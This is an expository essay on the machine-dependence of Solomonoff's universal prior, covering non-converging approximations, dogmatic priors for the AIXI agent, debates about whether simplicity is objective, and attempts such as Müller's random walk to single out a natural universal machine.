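An approximation is only useful if someone can run it, so it has to be a computable predictor. Putnam's procedure turns any computable predictor into a computable sequence on which the predictor never gives the correct next digit a probability above 1/2. The predictor therefore gives the first n digits of this sequence a probability of at most 2⁻ⁿ, and the whole infinite sequence a probability of zero. A second approximation fails on its own sequence but may give the first one's sequence a positive probability. In that case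 the condition for the Blackwell–Dubins theorem does not hold, and there is no guarantee that the two approximations will ever agree.

For example, suppose predictor A always gives each digit a probability of 1/2. Predictor B gives half its prior to the hypothesis that every digit is 0, and half to the hypothesis that the digits come from a fair coin. Before seeing any data, B gives an endless run of 0s a probability of 1/2, and A gives it zero. If the first ten digits are all 0s, B's probability rises to 1,024/1,025, while A's stays at zero. The two predictors now disagree more than they did before seeing the same data, and more 0s would widen the gap.

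Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart proved a general result in 2018 that includes this case. If one prior gives positive probability to something another rules out, the first must also give positive probability to the two ending up in complete disagreement after seeing the same evidence.

Sterkenburg observes that any computable prediction method counts as an approximation to Solomonoff's predictor if we choose the machine to suit it. We can design a universal machine that, within some fixed limit on computing time, imitates only that method. Someone who wants to exclude predictor A as too crude therefore needs a reason to prefer some machines to others, and convergence was supposed to make such a reason unnecessary.

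Finding the right machine would not completely solve the problem either. Neth notes that two people using the same machine could approximate its distribution in different ways, and these approximations might also fail to converge.

Requiring all acceptable approximations to give probability zero to the same events would restore convergence. But each approximation gives probability zero to some computable sequence, so they would all have to rule out the same computable sequences in advance. The universal distribution appealed to people because it doesn't rule out any computable sequence.

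Another possible reply is that the approximations are only tools for calculation, and that the person using them holds the uncomputable prior. Neth accepts that this would avoid the dilemma, but doubts that a physical person or machine could hold such a prior. He finds it more plausible that whatever a physical agent represents and acts on is computable.

The dilemma shows that approximations can disagree forever, but not that good ones will do so on the data people actually encounter. Putnam's procedure has to run the predictor again for every digit, so a powerful approximation might fail only on sequences that rarely occur in nature. That may well be true, but a defender who relies on it is making an assumption about nature, and can no longer claim that the universal distribution needs no assumptions beyond computability.

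### Agents that act on a universal prior

A predictor sees the next digit whether or not it predicted it correctly, so its mistakes provide evidence against the hypotheses that caused them. An agent that chooses actions sees only the results of the actions it takes. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that, because of this difference, the invariance theorem does not protect an agent from a bad choice of universal machine the way it protects a predictor.

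Leike and Hutter study AIXI, an idealised agent that Hutter had defined earlier. AIXI has a universal prior over computable environments, which are rules that determine what the agent observes and how much reward it receives after each action. It chooses the actions with the highest expected future reward. They scale the rewards so that the expected total always lies between 0 and 1.

Leike and Hutter's main example is the dogmatic prior, which can be built around any computable policy (a rule for choosing actions), such as always doing nothing. The prior gives a large weight to an environment that behaves exactly like the ordinary universal mixture as long as the agent follows the policy, but gives zero reward forever after the agent first departs from it. Leike and Hutter call this outcome hell. The ordinary mixture gets a small weight. The dogmatic prior is still universal, because every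 computable environment has a positive weight.

Suppose the hell environment has 100 times the weight of the ordinary mixture, and the agent expects a value of 0.3 from continuing to follow the policy. If it departs from the policy, it expects zero from the hell environment and at most 1 from the ordinary mixture. The mixture has only 1/101 of the total weight, so the expected value of departing is less than 0.01. The agent therefore follows the policy, and will continue to as long as it expects more than 0.01 from doing so.

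Experience can't correct this belief. While the agent follows the policy, both hypotheses give the same probability to everything it observes, so the weights stay at 100 to 1. The agent could learn that there is no hell only by departing from the policy, and it never has enough reason to risk that.

The machine behind this prior can be less strange than U_bad. In this example, it can run any program of the original machine with a prefix of only seven bits. In the other direction, the prefix length depends mainly on the length of the description of the original machine and the policy, and a policy of doing nothing has a short description. So small invariance constants in both directions don't protect the agent.

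Leike and Hutter apply the result to a task in which the agent receives a reward of 1 for each digit it predicts correctly. A policy that gets every third digit right earns an average reward of 1/3, which is enough to keep a dogmatic agent following it. The agent then does worse than random guessing, which gets half the digits right. But if the agent cares only about its next reward, the threat of a bad future has no effect, and AIXI succeeds at prediction with any universal prior.

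The choice of machine also affects a proposed measure of intelligence. Shane Legg and Hutter defined an agent's intelligence as the reward it earns across all computable environments, weighted by a universal prior. AIXI gets the highest possible score if the same prior defines both the agent and the measure. If the priors differ, AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum, and for some priors the policy of doing nothing scores arbitrarily close to the maximum. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a theory of intelligence relative to the choice of universal machine.

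Some guarantees don't depend on the choice of universal machine. AIXI still learns to predict how much reward its own policy will bring, though it may learn nothing about better policies that it never tries. And in some classes of environment where the agent can always recover from its mistakes, an agent that looks far enough ahead eventually does as well as possible, whatever its prior.

Tor Lattimore proposed a more general remedy in 2013, an agent called BayesExp that sometimes explores even when exploring has lower expected reward under its prior. Its average performance approaches the best achievable from the situations it reaches, whichever universal machine defines its prior. But by then it may have fallen into a trap where even the best achievable reward is very low. It also has to explore by taking actions that it expects to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

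## What simplicity realism claims, and the philosophical arguments about it

The proofs about universal machines don't settle which machine to use. Müller could not justify preferring U_nice to U_bad, but many people would share his preference. They would say that the string of coin tosses really is complex and that its complexity is just hidden in the design of U_bad. *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* lists "Is complexity objective?" as an unsolved problem, because nobody seems able to define complexity without first choosing a machine.

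In 2021 Carlsmith gave the name "simplicity realism" to the view that simplicity is in some deep sense objective, so that all or most sufficiently intelligent beings, across all or most possible worlds, could agree on it. He was discussing a common remedy for the problem of choosing a machine, which is to allow only machines that seem simple, natural or reasonable. If all such machines can imitate each other with short prefixes, the constants in the invariance theorem are small and the choice among them matters much less. But this remedy relies on a notion of simplicity that program length can't supply, and Carlsmith noticed that some people seem to hope or assume that such a notion exists. Together with Occam's razor, simplicity realism implies that there is a single correct prior, which he called the "One True Prior". In his 2023 report, Carlsmith added that realists think the various measures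 of simplicity all imperfectly track the same thing.

### Three claims in one view

Realism joins three claims:

- Independence: there are facts about which of two things is simpler, and they do not depend on a language or machine.
- Guidance: hypotheses that are simpler in this sense are more probable before anyone sees evidence.
- Tracking: the measures people use, such as program length, are rough measurements of this simplicity.

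Someone could accept independence and reject guidance. Whether a number is prime doesn't depend on whether we write it in binary or decimal, but nobody thinks a star is more likely to have a prime number of planets. Simplicity could likewise be objective without making a theory more likely to be true.

One can also accept guidance without independence, by replacing objective simplicity with simplicity in a particular language. A physicist might think that laws that are short in the current notation of physics are more likely to be true, because centuries of successful work have shaped that notation. She could accept that a different notation would rank the laws differently, and that its ranking would be a worse guide to which laws are true.

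Tracking can fail even if the other two claims are true. *Further Experimental Evidence against the Utility of Occam's Razor*, which draws on the philosopher Mario Bunge, points out that the world might be intrinsically simple without its simplicity matching shortness in an arbitrary language. Our measures might also agree with each other because they all track something that isn't objective, such as how easily a human brain handles a pattern. A creature with a different brain might then have different measures that also agree with each other.

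### What realism would settle

If independence and tracking are true, a realist has a reason to exclude some machines. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) describes a language rigged much like U_bad, and calls the question of what makes a language "reasonable" a long-standing open problem. In principle, the realist can answer that a language is unreasonable if its program lengths are far from the real complexities. But the realist can't check this by measuring the machine's own program length, because that requires another machine. *Grounding Occam's Razor in a Formal Theory of Simplicity* (2020) notes that choosing the simplest machine this way leads to a regress.

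Realism would also help to explain why Occam's razor works. Bunge thought it indefensible that a theory's acceptability should depend on the language it is written in. If independence and guidance are true, acceptability doesn't depend on language, and scientists who prefer short theories succeed because length in their notation roughly measures an objective simplicity that tends to accompany truth. However, this explanation assumes guidance, and we could still ask why objectively simple theories should tend to be true.

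Finally, realism could decide between hypotheses that predict exactly the same observations.

### Our physics or a Game of Life

Carlsmith's example of such a choice uses the Game of Life, which runs on a grid of cells. One hypothesis is that the laws of physics are fundamental, and the other is that a Game of Life has been running for an immense time and now contains patterns that simulate those laws and us. The Game of Life can imitate any Turing machine, so it can run this simulation if any computer can.

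In Solomonoff's theory, each hypothesis is a program that prints our observations. Two different programs could print the same ones. The first applies the laws of physics and picks out what a particular observer sees. The second applies the rules of the Game of Life, finds a simulation of our world somewhere in the grid, and picks out the same observer. The second would take vastly longer to run, but the universal distribution penalises only length. Carlsmith compares this to the Mandelbrot set, a fractal that may be easier to specify as a whole than any one patch of it. Similarly, a simple world that eventually contains a copy of ours might be easier to specify than ours alone. It might not be, though, because the directions for finding the copy also add to the program's length.

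Suppose machine A has built-in instructions for grids of cells, and machine B has built-in instructions for the continuous fields that physicists use. The lengths below are invented.

| Hypothesis | Bits on machine A | Bits on machine B |
|---|---|---|
| Physics is fundamental | 2,310 | 2,290 |
| A Game of Life simulates physics | 2,300 | 2,300 |

If we count only these two programs, someone using machine A favours the Game of Life by 1,024 to 1, and someone using machine B favours fundamental physics by the same ratio. Neither machine is as contrived as U_bad. A commenter on *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* similarly says that every language has some bias, with Turing machines favouring cellular automata and other possible languages favouring continuous mathematics.

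Now suppose both people record a billion digits of observations. Both programs print every digit correctly, so the odds don't change. The two people also make the same predictions. Solomonoff's convergence theorem holds for both, but it covers only what they will observe, so they can't use it to determine which world they live in.

If independence is true, at least one of the machines ranks the two hypotheses wrongly. But to conclude anything about our world, the realist also needs guidance. Someone could agree that the Game of Life is simpler and see no reason to think we live in it. Carlsmith says that even if we grant realism, we can ask why simplicity should be a guide to what is really going on. Tracking would also have to be very precise, because the programs differ by ten bits in about 2,300, less than half of one per cent. A measure with an error of one per cent could easily put them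 in the wrong order.

### Evidence from agreement and from physics

Carlsmith has the impression that different measures of complexity often reach similar conclusions, "though this could have many explanations". For example, in Python, Lisp and binary lambda calculus, the shortest program that prints a million ones is far shorter than the shortest program that prints the results of a million coin tosses. A realist can compare these languages to thermometers. Mercury and alcohol thermometers that agree at two fixed points differ slightly in between, but people had good reason to think that both responded to something real long before physicists could define temperature.

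However, the invariance theorem explains much of the agreement. The complexities of these two strings differ by almost a million bits, so two languages can rank them in opposite orders only if at least one language needs a huge interpreter to run the other's programs. Python and Lisp have short interpreters for each other, so they would agree even if simplicity weren't objective.

The realist can then ask why the interpreters are short, given how differently these languages work. A sceptic will answer that people designed all of them, and wanted systems with few rules that other people could learn. So the agreement is evidence that the measures track something, but what they track could be human convenience.

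Another argument for simplicity realism comes from the laws of physics, which some people think we could write as a fairly short Python program. Most possible rules have no short program, so this would be surprising if simplicity had nothing to do with truth. Scientists have also often succeeded by choosing simple theories. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) accepts that one can appeal to this record, but warns that we need to check which version of the razor led to those successes.

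A sceptic can reply that physicists developed much of their notation to state physical laws. Maxwell published his theory of electromagnetism as twenty equations, and Oliver Heaviside later used vectors to reduce them to four, which shortened the theory without any change in the world. A realist can point out that calculus was invented almost two centuries before Maxwell used it for electromagnetism. This suggests that the brevity of physics partly reflects how well the world suits the mathematics people have developed, and isn't only a trick of notation. Beings with different mathematics might still find other laws brief.

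### Kolmogorov complexity as an objective definition

In the standard textbook on Kolmogorov complexity, Ming Li and Paul Vitányi call it an "objective and absolute definition of 'simplicity'". Sterkenburg (2016) quotes this passage in *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor* and disagrees, because there seems to be no principled way to choose the most natural machine. Kolmogorov was more cautious, calling complexity "almost invariant".

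Changing the machine can change which of two hypotheses is simpler, so choosing a machine is different from choosing a unit of length. A defender of the textbook could say the two are alike, since a plank's length is objective even though we need metres or feet to measure it. But changing from metres to feet never changes which of two planks is longer. The defender can reply that the order of two hypotheses won't change if their difference in complexity is large compared with the constants. That is true once we have fixed a set of machines with small constants, but the realist still has to justify the set.

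### Swinburne's argument that simplicity is evidence of truth

The philosopher Richard Swinburne defends guidance directly. *Is Simplicity Evidence of Truth?* (2007) quotes his thesis that the simplest theory is most likely to be true among those that have equal scope, predict the data equally well and fit equally well with background knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him as calling this an "ultimate a priori epistemic principle", meaning that we know it without evidence and can't derive it from anything more basic. According to *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, he regards the razor as basic in the same way as the law of non-contradiction.

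The Stanford Encyclopedia objects that an a priori defence of simplicity can be hard to distinguish from no defence at all. Swinburne's supporters can reply that justification has to stop somewhere, and that anyone who rejects the simplicity principle will struggle to justify any prediction. But a person can avoid that problem by adopting a prior without believing it is the only correct one.

Swinburne also needs a way to tell which theory is simpler, and *Swinburne on the Simplicity of Theism* (Langtry, 2011) collects Swinburne's criteria. A simple theory postulates few things, few properties, few kinds of each, and few laws. To deal with differences of language, Swinburne judges each hypothesis by its simplest formulation. He counts "green" as one property because people define it by similarity to examples, and a combination of such properties as two or more.

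Langtry replies that we often can't count properties in this way. Being a bachelor could count as two properties (unmarried and a man) or four (unmarried, adult, male and human). Swinburne also prefers theories whose properties are easier to observe, but what is easy to observe normally depends on the observing species' senses. Swinburne answers that the observability of some properties depends logically on the observability of others. Langtry thinks this answer works only if some laws of nature, such as laws about wavelengths of radiation, are logically necessary.

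### Grue and the choice of language

Nelson Goodman's word "grue" shows why the choice of basic properties matters. An object is grue if it is green and someone observes it before a chosen moment, such as midnight tonight, or if it is blue and nobody observes it before then. Every emerald observed so far is green, so it is also grue. The hypotheses "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" therefore fit the evidence equally well. But if a miner digs up a new emerald tomorrow, the first hypothesis predicts that it will be green and the second that it will be blue.

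The green hypothesis seems simpler because the definition of grue mentions two colours and a time. *Goodman's new riddle of induction* explains Goodman's answer, which introduces a second word, "bleen". An object is bleen if it is blue and someone has observed it before midnight, or if it is green and nobody has. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would define a green object as one that is grue if someone has observed it before midnight and bleen if nobody has. In their language, the green hypothesis is the one that mentions a time.

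In terms of program length, this dispute is about a constant. Suppose that the extra definition takes 50 bits in either language. Then English speakers prefer green to grue by about a quadrillion to one, and speakers of the other language prefer grue by the same odds. Both hypotheses make the same predictions until midnight, so until then the odds depend entirely on those 50 bits, even though some measures of simplicity become independent of the language in the limit, as the Stanford Encyclopedia mentions. Tomorrow's first emerald will refute one of the hypotheses, but a new version of grue with a later midnight will fit that emerald too. In the Game of Life case, no observation ever refutes either hypothesis.

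A realist might reply that grue is an artificial property, cobbled together from two colours and a time. Titelbaum (2010), in *Not Enough There There*, answers that we rely on plenty of properties like this. As a graduate student he lived in three places in turn, so "at home" meant one location in his first year and others later. He could still safely predict that he would be at home at the end of the day. Aristotle's followers thought for centuries that objects naturally move in straight lines below the Moon and in circles above it, and they didn't find this rule artificial.

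Titelbaum also proves that the problem isn't limited to strange words for colours. He asks what it would take for evidence to favour one hypothesis over another as a matter of objective fact, and shows that two requirements conflict:

- Evidence sometimes favours one hypothesis over another even though it doesn't logically imply or rule out either.
- No property gets special treatment. If swapping some words for properties turns each hypothesis into the other and leaves the meaning of the evidence unchanged, then the evidence favours neither.

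The emerald example illustrates the conflict. The evidence is that every emerald observed before midnight is green, or equivalently, that every one is grue. If we swap "green" and "grue", the evidence keeps its meaning, but the prediction that tomorrow's emerald will be green becomes the prediction that it will be grue. So if no property is special, the evidence can't favour green over grue. Titelbaum shows how to construct a language that allows such a swap for any evidence and any two hypotheses that have no special logical connections.

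Any method that goes beyond logic must therefore prefer some properties before it takes in any evidence. This applies to informal judgement as well as formal rules, and Titelbaum explicitly includes methods that look for the simplest theory consistent with the evidence.

### Natural properties

A realist can accept this theorem and still say that some properties really are special. The philosopher David Lewis held that certain properties are natural, meaning roughly that they mark real divisions in the world and appear in its laws. Mass and electric charge are plausible examples, but grue is not. A realist could define simplicity as shortness in a language whose basic words stand for natural properties, and this would make independence true.

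Titelbaum grants that there may be natural properties, but doubts that we could find out which they are. He imagines Pedro, who wants to know which hypothesis his evidence favours and needs a list of natural properties to do so. Pedro tries to work out the list from his evidence, but he can't tell which list the evidence favours until he has the list. Working out the list and the favoured hypothesis together doesn't help, because the theorem applies to the combined procedure too.

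Lewis also thought that words tend to refer to natural properties, which might give Pedro a reason to trust long-established words like "green". Titelbaum gives a counterexample from the late eighteenth century. Chemists had long used the word "phlogiston" for a substance they thought burning objects gave off, and "oxygen" was a new word in a rival theory, so anyone who trusted the older word would have chosen the wrong theory.

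The realist could claim that we know the natural properties a priori. Titelbaum can't rule this out, but he says nobody has seriously explained how we would. Alternatively, the realist could say that there are facts about what the evidence favours, but that nobody can determine them. Titelbaum calls this hard externalism and thinks it has strange consequences.

He gives the example of Roxy, a scientist whose evidence favours neither the oxygen theory nor the phlogiston theory. She imagines an experiment and predicts the result that the oxygen theory implies. Since oxygen is in fact a natural kind, hard externalists must say that her prediction is justified. She does the same for many more experiments, carrying out none of them, and concludes that the oxygen theory is true because it matches all her predictions. Titelbaum expects committed externalists to accept such consequences, and a simplicity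 realist could do the same. There would then be a correct prior, but we could not check how close ours was to it.

### Whether our sense of simplicity comes from how our brains evolved

Carlsmith suspects that realists are mistaking a fact about human brains for a fact about the world. Natural selection shaped our brains to process information in this world, and beings with other brains, or in other worlds, might find different things simple.

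Some of our categories clearly depend on our bodies. Titelbaum notes that how people group objects by colour depends a lot on their retinas, and that we can't see most wavelengths of light. The chemicals that people can smell have almost no underlying scientific unity, though "odourless" may once have seemed like a natural property.

A realist can reply that evolution gives us reason to trust our sense of simplicity. Animals that expected the wrong patterns to continue would have starved or been eaten, so the survivors' expectations should fit the world fairly well. Titelbaum himself thinks it very likely that evolution, cultural change and scientific progress have brought our list of natural properties close to the true one.

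This reply works best for hypotheses that make different predictions about things that mattered to our ancestors. It doesn't help with the Game of Life, because an animal would have had the same chance of survival in fundamental physics as in a perfect simulation, so natural selection could not have improved our judgement about which is more likely. The full version of realism also requires that intelligent beings in other worlds would agree with us, and the fact that our judgements fit this world doesn't show that they would.

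### Alternatives to realism

Titelbaum prefers subjectivism, his name for the view that evidence favours one hypothesis over another only relative to something about the person, such as a prior or a native language. On this view, as on the standard view among Bayesians, two people with different priors can see the same evidence, reason perfectly and still disagree.

Sterkenburg quotes Solomonoff as saying that he had long considered the dependence on a machine "a serious flaw" and had looked for an objective machine. In his later writings, Solomonoff accepted the choice of machine as an unavoidable, subjective part of what a person brings to a problem. The universal distribution on any machine is a weighted mixture of hypotheses. In 2013, Ian Wood, Peter Sunehag and Hutter published a proof that every mixture of all the semi-computable hypotheses with a semi-computable prior is also the universal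 distribution on some universal machine. So choosing a machine is no more objective than choosing one of these priors.

The drawback is that subjectivists can't say that someone who uses U_bad and updates correctly has made a mistake. They can only say that they themselves use a different prior. Realists find this hard to accept, and the dispute is sharpest when the evidence will never lead the two people to agree.

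One can also keep only the methodological razor and treat simplicity as a practical aid. Sober finds simplicity's practical appeal obvious, but not the idea that it is a guide to truth. On this view, a physicist should ignore the Game of Life because simulating it would be a hopeless way to calculate an orbit, but that is no reason to think it doesn't exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes two positions that give simplicity a larger role without making it a universal guide to truth. W. V. Quine thought that practical advantages are themselves rational grounds for choosing a theory. Sober argues that parsimony can be evidence in a particular field, but only because of background facts about that field.

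Some of the people Carlsmith spoke to reinterpreted the prior as a matter of ethics, a view he calls "simplicity as love". On this view, choosing a machine on which a hypothesis has a short program means that you care more about that possibility, not that you think it is more likely. Someone who uses machine B, for instance, cares more about what happens if physics is fundamental than about what happens if a Game of Life is simulating it. Caring is a preference, so it doesn't matter that the choice of machine is arbitrary.

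Carlsmith is sceptical of the view that a prior's weights only measure how much we care about each possibility, especially when people offer it casually, without working out what it would mean to abandon or radically revise the theory of knowledge. The same prior determines what we expect from tomorrow's emerald, or from a bridge we are about to cross. If its weights only measure how much we care, our confidence that the bridge will hold is partly a preference too.

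### Carlsmith's verdict

Carlsmith wrote in 2021 that realism "feels like a bit much" to him, mainly because of his suspicion about human brains. But he didn't reject it, and thought simplicity might appear so often, or be so similar to other things we treat as objective, that realism would be justified. In the meantime, he asked people who rely on realism to say so, whether they use it to limit the choice of machine or to justify Occam's razor.

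Carlsmith's position in 2023 was much the same. He wrote that the view perhaps has merit, but "I don't, personally, want to assume it". He added that without an objective sense of simplicity, it becomes more important to say which sense we mean. In discussing scheming, he often uses parameter simplicity, by which an algorithm is simpler if a network uses fewer parameters to encode it. He prefers this measure partly because it doesn't require rewriting the algorithm in an arbitrary programming language.

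## Attempts to single out a natural universal machine

Unlike parameter simplicity, the universal distribution requires a universal machine. Several researchers have looked for a rule that would favour machines like U_nice over machines like U_bad without relying on a prior sense of what is simple.

### Short interpreters and the circle

Rathmanner and Hutter suggest counting a machine as natural if its programs need only a short interpreter to run on an agreed reference machine. If U_nice is the reference machine, the rule excludes U_bad, because U_nice needs a million-digit prefix to imitate it. But if U_bad is the reference machine, both machines pass, because U_bad can imitate U_nice with one extra digit. So the rule excludes U_bad only if we start from U_nice or something like it.

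We could require each machine to have a short interpreter for the other. U_nice and U_bad would then fail as a pair, but we still wouldn't know which one to reject. U_bad would also pass when paired with similar machines, such as one that works like U_bad but swaps 0s and 1s in its output. As *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out, such requirements still leave us to choose a reference machine.

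The two-way rule also admits machines it should exclude, such as the one behind the dogmatic prior. The same work describes another such machine, which runs every program of an ordinary machine with no extra digits. To imitate it, the ordinary machine needs little more than descriptions of itself and of the axioms of arithmetic. The work lists both machines among those we should consider unnatural.

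Rathmanner and Hutter admit that choosing the most natural machine as the reference would be circular. They instead accept any machine that is intuitively natural, so they rely on intuition for what the rule was supposed to provide.

### Müller's random walk

Müller tried to avoid the circularity by using every universal machine as a reference at once. He expected unnatural machines to be hard to simulate, so a process in which machines simulate one another at random should rarely arrive at one.

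His process depends on the fact that a machine that has read part of its input treats the rest as some other machine would. After U_bad reads a 1, for example, it behaves exactly like U_nice. The process works as follows:

1. Start at any universal machine.
2. Find out which machine it would imitate after reading a 0, and which after reading a 1. At least one of these is universal.
3. If both are universal, toss a coin to choose between them. Otherwise move to the universal one.
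4. Repeat from the new machine.

A machine's natural weight would be the share of steps that this walk spends at that machine in the long run. Together, these shares form a stationary distribution, which means that taking another step doesn't change them.

A simpler walk between two machines, A and B, shows how this could work. At each step, the walk moves from A to B with probability 1/1,000 and from B to A with probability 1/2. In the long run it makes as many moves in one direction as in the other, so it spends 500 times as long at A as at B. A's weight is 500/501, wherever the walk started.

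If the universal machines had weights like these, Müller could take a weighted average of the probabilities they give to a string. No one would have to choose a machine, and he hoped that machines like U_bad would contribute very little to the average.

### Why the walk never settles down

Müller proved that the set of all universal machines has no stationary distribution. His proof uses an endless chain of machines, M₁, M₂, M₃ and so on. Machine Mᵢ first reads i digits. If they are all 0s, it then behaves like an ordinary universal machine. Otherwise, it behaves like the next machine in the chain. Every machine in the chain is universal, because a long enough string of 0s makes it imitate an ordinary universal machine.

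The walk moves from M₁ to M₂ with probability 1/2, from M₂ to M₃ with probability 3/4, from M₃ to M₄ with probability 7/8, and so on. Multiplying the probabilities along the whole chain shows that a walk that reaches M₁ has about a 29% chance of staying in the chain forever. The further it gets, the less likely it is to ever leave, and at M₁₀ the chance is less than 1 in 512.

Every universal machine can imitate M₁, so the walk can reach the chain from anywhere, and each time it does, it may never come back. With probability 1, it therefore visits each machine only finitely many times, and every machine's long-run share of visits is zero. These shares can't add up to one, so they can't serve as weights. Müller compares M₁ to a computer virus because each machine in the chain mostly imitates slightly altered copies of itself.

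These machines are contrived, but excluding them for that reason would require a way to identify contrived machines, which the walk was meant to provide. Müller also gives a second proof that doesn't use the chain.

### Renaming the outputs

The second proof relies on renaming the strings that machines print. A renaming is a computable rule that pairs each string with exactly one string, such as "exchange all 0s and 1s", which turns 10111 into 01000. If we apply the same renaming to the outputs of every machine, the machines imitate one another exactly as before, with the same prefixes. The walk depends only on these prefixes, so a machine and its renamed version must have the same weight. A string and its renamed version must therefore have the same probability.

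But any string can be turned into any other by some renaming, so all strings would have the same probability. There are infinitely many strings, so that probability would have to be zero. A stationary distribution would also give every universal machine a positive weight, and therefore every string a positive probability. These two results contradict each other, so there is no stationary distribution.

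The argument also shows that Müller's method could not have achieved its purpose, which was to explain why his string of a million coin tosses is more complex than a million 0s. One renaming swaps these two strings, so any method that gives equal weight to machines that differ only by a renaming must treat the strings as equally probable.

Müller gives renaming a physical interpretation. To measure the complexity of the state of a gas in a box, we have to describe the state as a string, which could list the particles' positions before their velocities or the other way round. A computable renaming converts one code into the other, and may change the string's complexity. He concludes that every attempt to remove the constants will face this ambiguity, and that "There is no way to get completely rid of machine-dependence".

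Müller proves this for his own method and argues for it in general. His argument works against any method that gives no reason to prefer one code to another. A realist about natural properties claims to have such a reason, though, and Müller's argument does not refute that claim. Like Titelbaum's theorem about swapping words for properties, the argument shows that a preference has to come from elsewhere, here from outside the theory of computation.

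The ambiguity is also small for some renamings. Exchanging 0s and 1s changes a string's complexity by only a few bits on an ordinary machine, because a short program can reverse the exchange. But the renaming that exchanges a million 0s with the coin tosses takes about a million digits to describe on U_nice. We could keep the ambiguity small by allowing only renamings with short descriptions, but we would need to choose a machine to measure their length.

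### What a restricted set of machines rescues

Müller's method does work for some smaller sets of machines. In his example, we choose a reset string, such as 11, and a universal machine U that can imitate every machine by reading a prefix that doesn't contain this string. We then modify all machines so that they start behaving like U whenever the reset string appears in the input.

A walk among the universal machines in this set can't follow an endless chain forever. From any machine, it has at least a 1/4 chance of resetting within the next two digits, so the chance of going 100 digits without a reset is less than one in a million. A stationary distribution therefore exists, and it gives the machine to which the walk resets a weight of at least 1/4.

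This removes some of the arbitrariness of choosing a single machine. The weights don't depend on where the walk starts, and they cover infinitely many machines. If the set also contains, for every machine, a version that swaps the 0s and 1s in its output, then 10111 and 01000 get the same probability. A single machine might give one of them a higher probability for no good reason.

But we still have to choose the reset string and U, and the weights depend on these choices. Müller also proves that if a set has a stationary distribution, renaming the outputs of all its machines produces another set that has one too. So we can't pick out one set as natural just because the method works for it.

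### Agreeing on a particular machine

People could also agree on a machine by convention, as they did with the metre. According to *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?* (Bauwens, Kozachinskiy and Shen, 2025), Kolmogorov doubted in 1965 that anyone could choose one non-arbitrarily, but he thought that the complexities given by reasonable candidates would differ by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands. If so, the complexity of a text as long as *War and Peace* would be well defined for practical purposes.

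In 1977, Levin described a way to construct specific machines and guessed that one version would keep the differences in complexity to a few tens of bits. He wanted small differences because many formulas use complexity as an exponent. For example, suppose we suspect that a record of 1,000 coin tosses is fake. Bauwens and colleagues describe a test that multiplies the probability of the record, 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, by 2 to the power of its complexity. If the complexity is 970 bits, the result is 2⁻³⁰, about one in a billion, which is strong evidence against a fair coin. On a machine that gives the record a complexity of 1,000 bits, the result is 1, which is no evidence.

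Bauwens and colleagues doubt that the differences are this small. They recall that on home computers with 32 kilobytes of memory, an interpreter or compiler for a language like Pascal could occupy several kilobytes, which suggests constants of 10,000 to 100,000 bits. Tromp's 829-bit interpreter for Brainfuck fits Kolmogorov's estimate better, but Brainfuck has only eight commands. The constants therefore seem to depend heavily on which languages we consider reasonable. Nobody else seems to have made essential use of Levin's machine or Chaitin's LISP-based machine.

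A stricter mathematical definition doesn't narrow the choice either. Kolmogorov required only that a machine's complexities never exceed those of any other machine by more than a constant. Solomonoff set a stronger condition, that the machine be able to imitate every other machine by means of a prefix. But Bauwens and colleagues prove that, for the basic version of Kolmogorov complexity, the two conditions allow the same measures of complexity.

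They also show how to build chosen operations into a machine. We can reserve a ten-bit codeword for each of a hundred or so useful operations, such as reversing the order of a pair. Adding a codeword to a program then makes the machine apply that operation to the program's output. This is useful for proving theorems with small constants, but it doesn't make the machine natural. If we put "ignore the input and print Müller's coin tosses" on the list, the complexity of that million-digit string would be at most 20 bits.

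### Machines with few physical parts

Another suggestion is to prefer machines that an engineer could build from few physical parts. This would count against U_bad, which needs memory to store the results of a million coin tosses. An engineer could remove that memory, and the machine would still be universal. Rathmanner and Hutter make a similar point by comparing such a machine to a computer with a long arbitrary number built into its hardware.

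However, we would need to decide what counts as one part. A transistor is one component to a circuit designer, but a physicist could describe it as a vast number of atoms. The available parts also depend on the laws of physics. In a world that ran on the rules of the Game of Life, the easiest machine to build would be a pattern of cells. It might favour different hypotheses from the computers we build, so the rule could give different priors in different worlds. We also learn from observation which parts our world contains, so we can't use this rule to choose a prior before seeing any evidence.

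A machine with fewer parts isn't always better, either. A designer can often leave out a part by making the programs longer, and counting parts gives no way to weigh the simpler machine against the longer programs.

### Starting with everything we know

Rathmanner and Hutter also propose giving the predictor background knowledge so that the choice of machine matters less. One way is to supply the knowledge as an extra input, so that a hypothesis counts as simple if it has a short program given what we already know. The other is to put the knowledge in front of the new data and predict how the combined string will continue. In the extreme case, the knowledge would include all of science. The data from even a short experiment would then come at the end of an enormous string, where they expect the choice of machine to have little influence on predictions.

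This is a good answer if we choose the machine before seeing the scientific record. Any machine with a short interpreter would probably have incurred most of its possible extra loss in predicting that record, and would now predict much as the others do. But if we choose the machine after seeing the record, we can rig it, as Müller rigged U_bad, so that a short program prints the whole record and then continues in some absurd way.

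More knowledge also cannot settle the choice between fundamental physics and a Game of Life that simulates it. Another problem arises if the record contains scientific theories as well as observations. Scientists chose those theories partly because they seemed simple, so the predictor would inherit their sense of simplicity.

In a more recent version of the idea, Bauwens and colleagues suggest using a large language model instead of the universal distribution to test whether data are random. Such a model assigns probabilities to strings, has learned from a huge amount of human writing and, unlike the universal distribution, can be run. But they point out that we would have to agree on which model to use and what to train it on, and they treat the proposal as close to science fiction.

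### Choosing the machine to fit the world

We could go further and choose a machine on which the world we observe has a short program, which Carlsmith calls rigging the machine. This choice would guarantee that our physics counts as simple, but people in any other computable world could do the same for theirs. So we could no longer find our world's simplicity surprising or treat it as support for Occam's razor.

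If we rig the machine to fit the evidence, we can also count the same evidence twice. Suppose two theories start out equally probable, and an experiment favours one by 1,000 to 1. If we then switch to a machine that makes the favoured theory ten bits shorter, the odds rise to about a million to one, although we have done only one experiment. If we instead keep the same machine and supply the result as background knowledge, we count it only once, through Bayes's rule.

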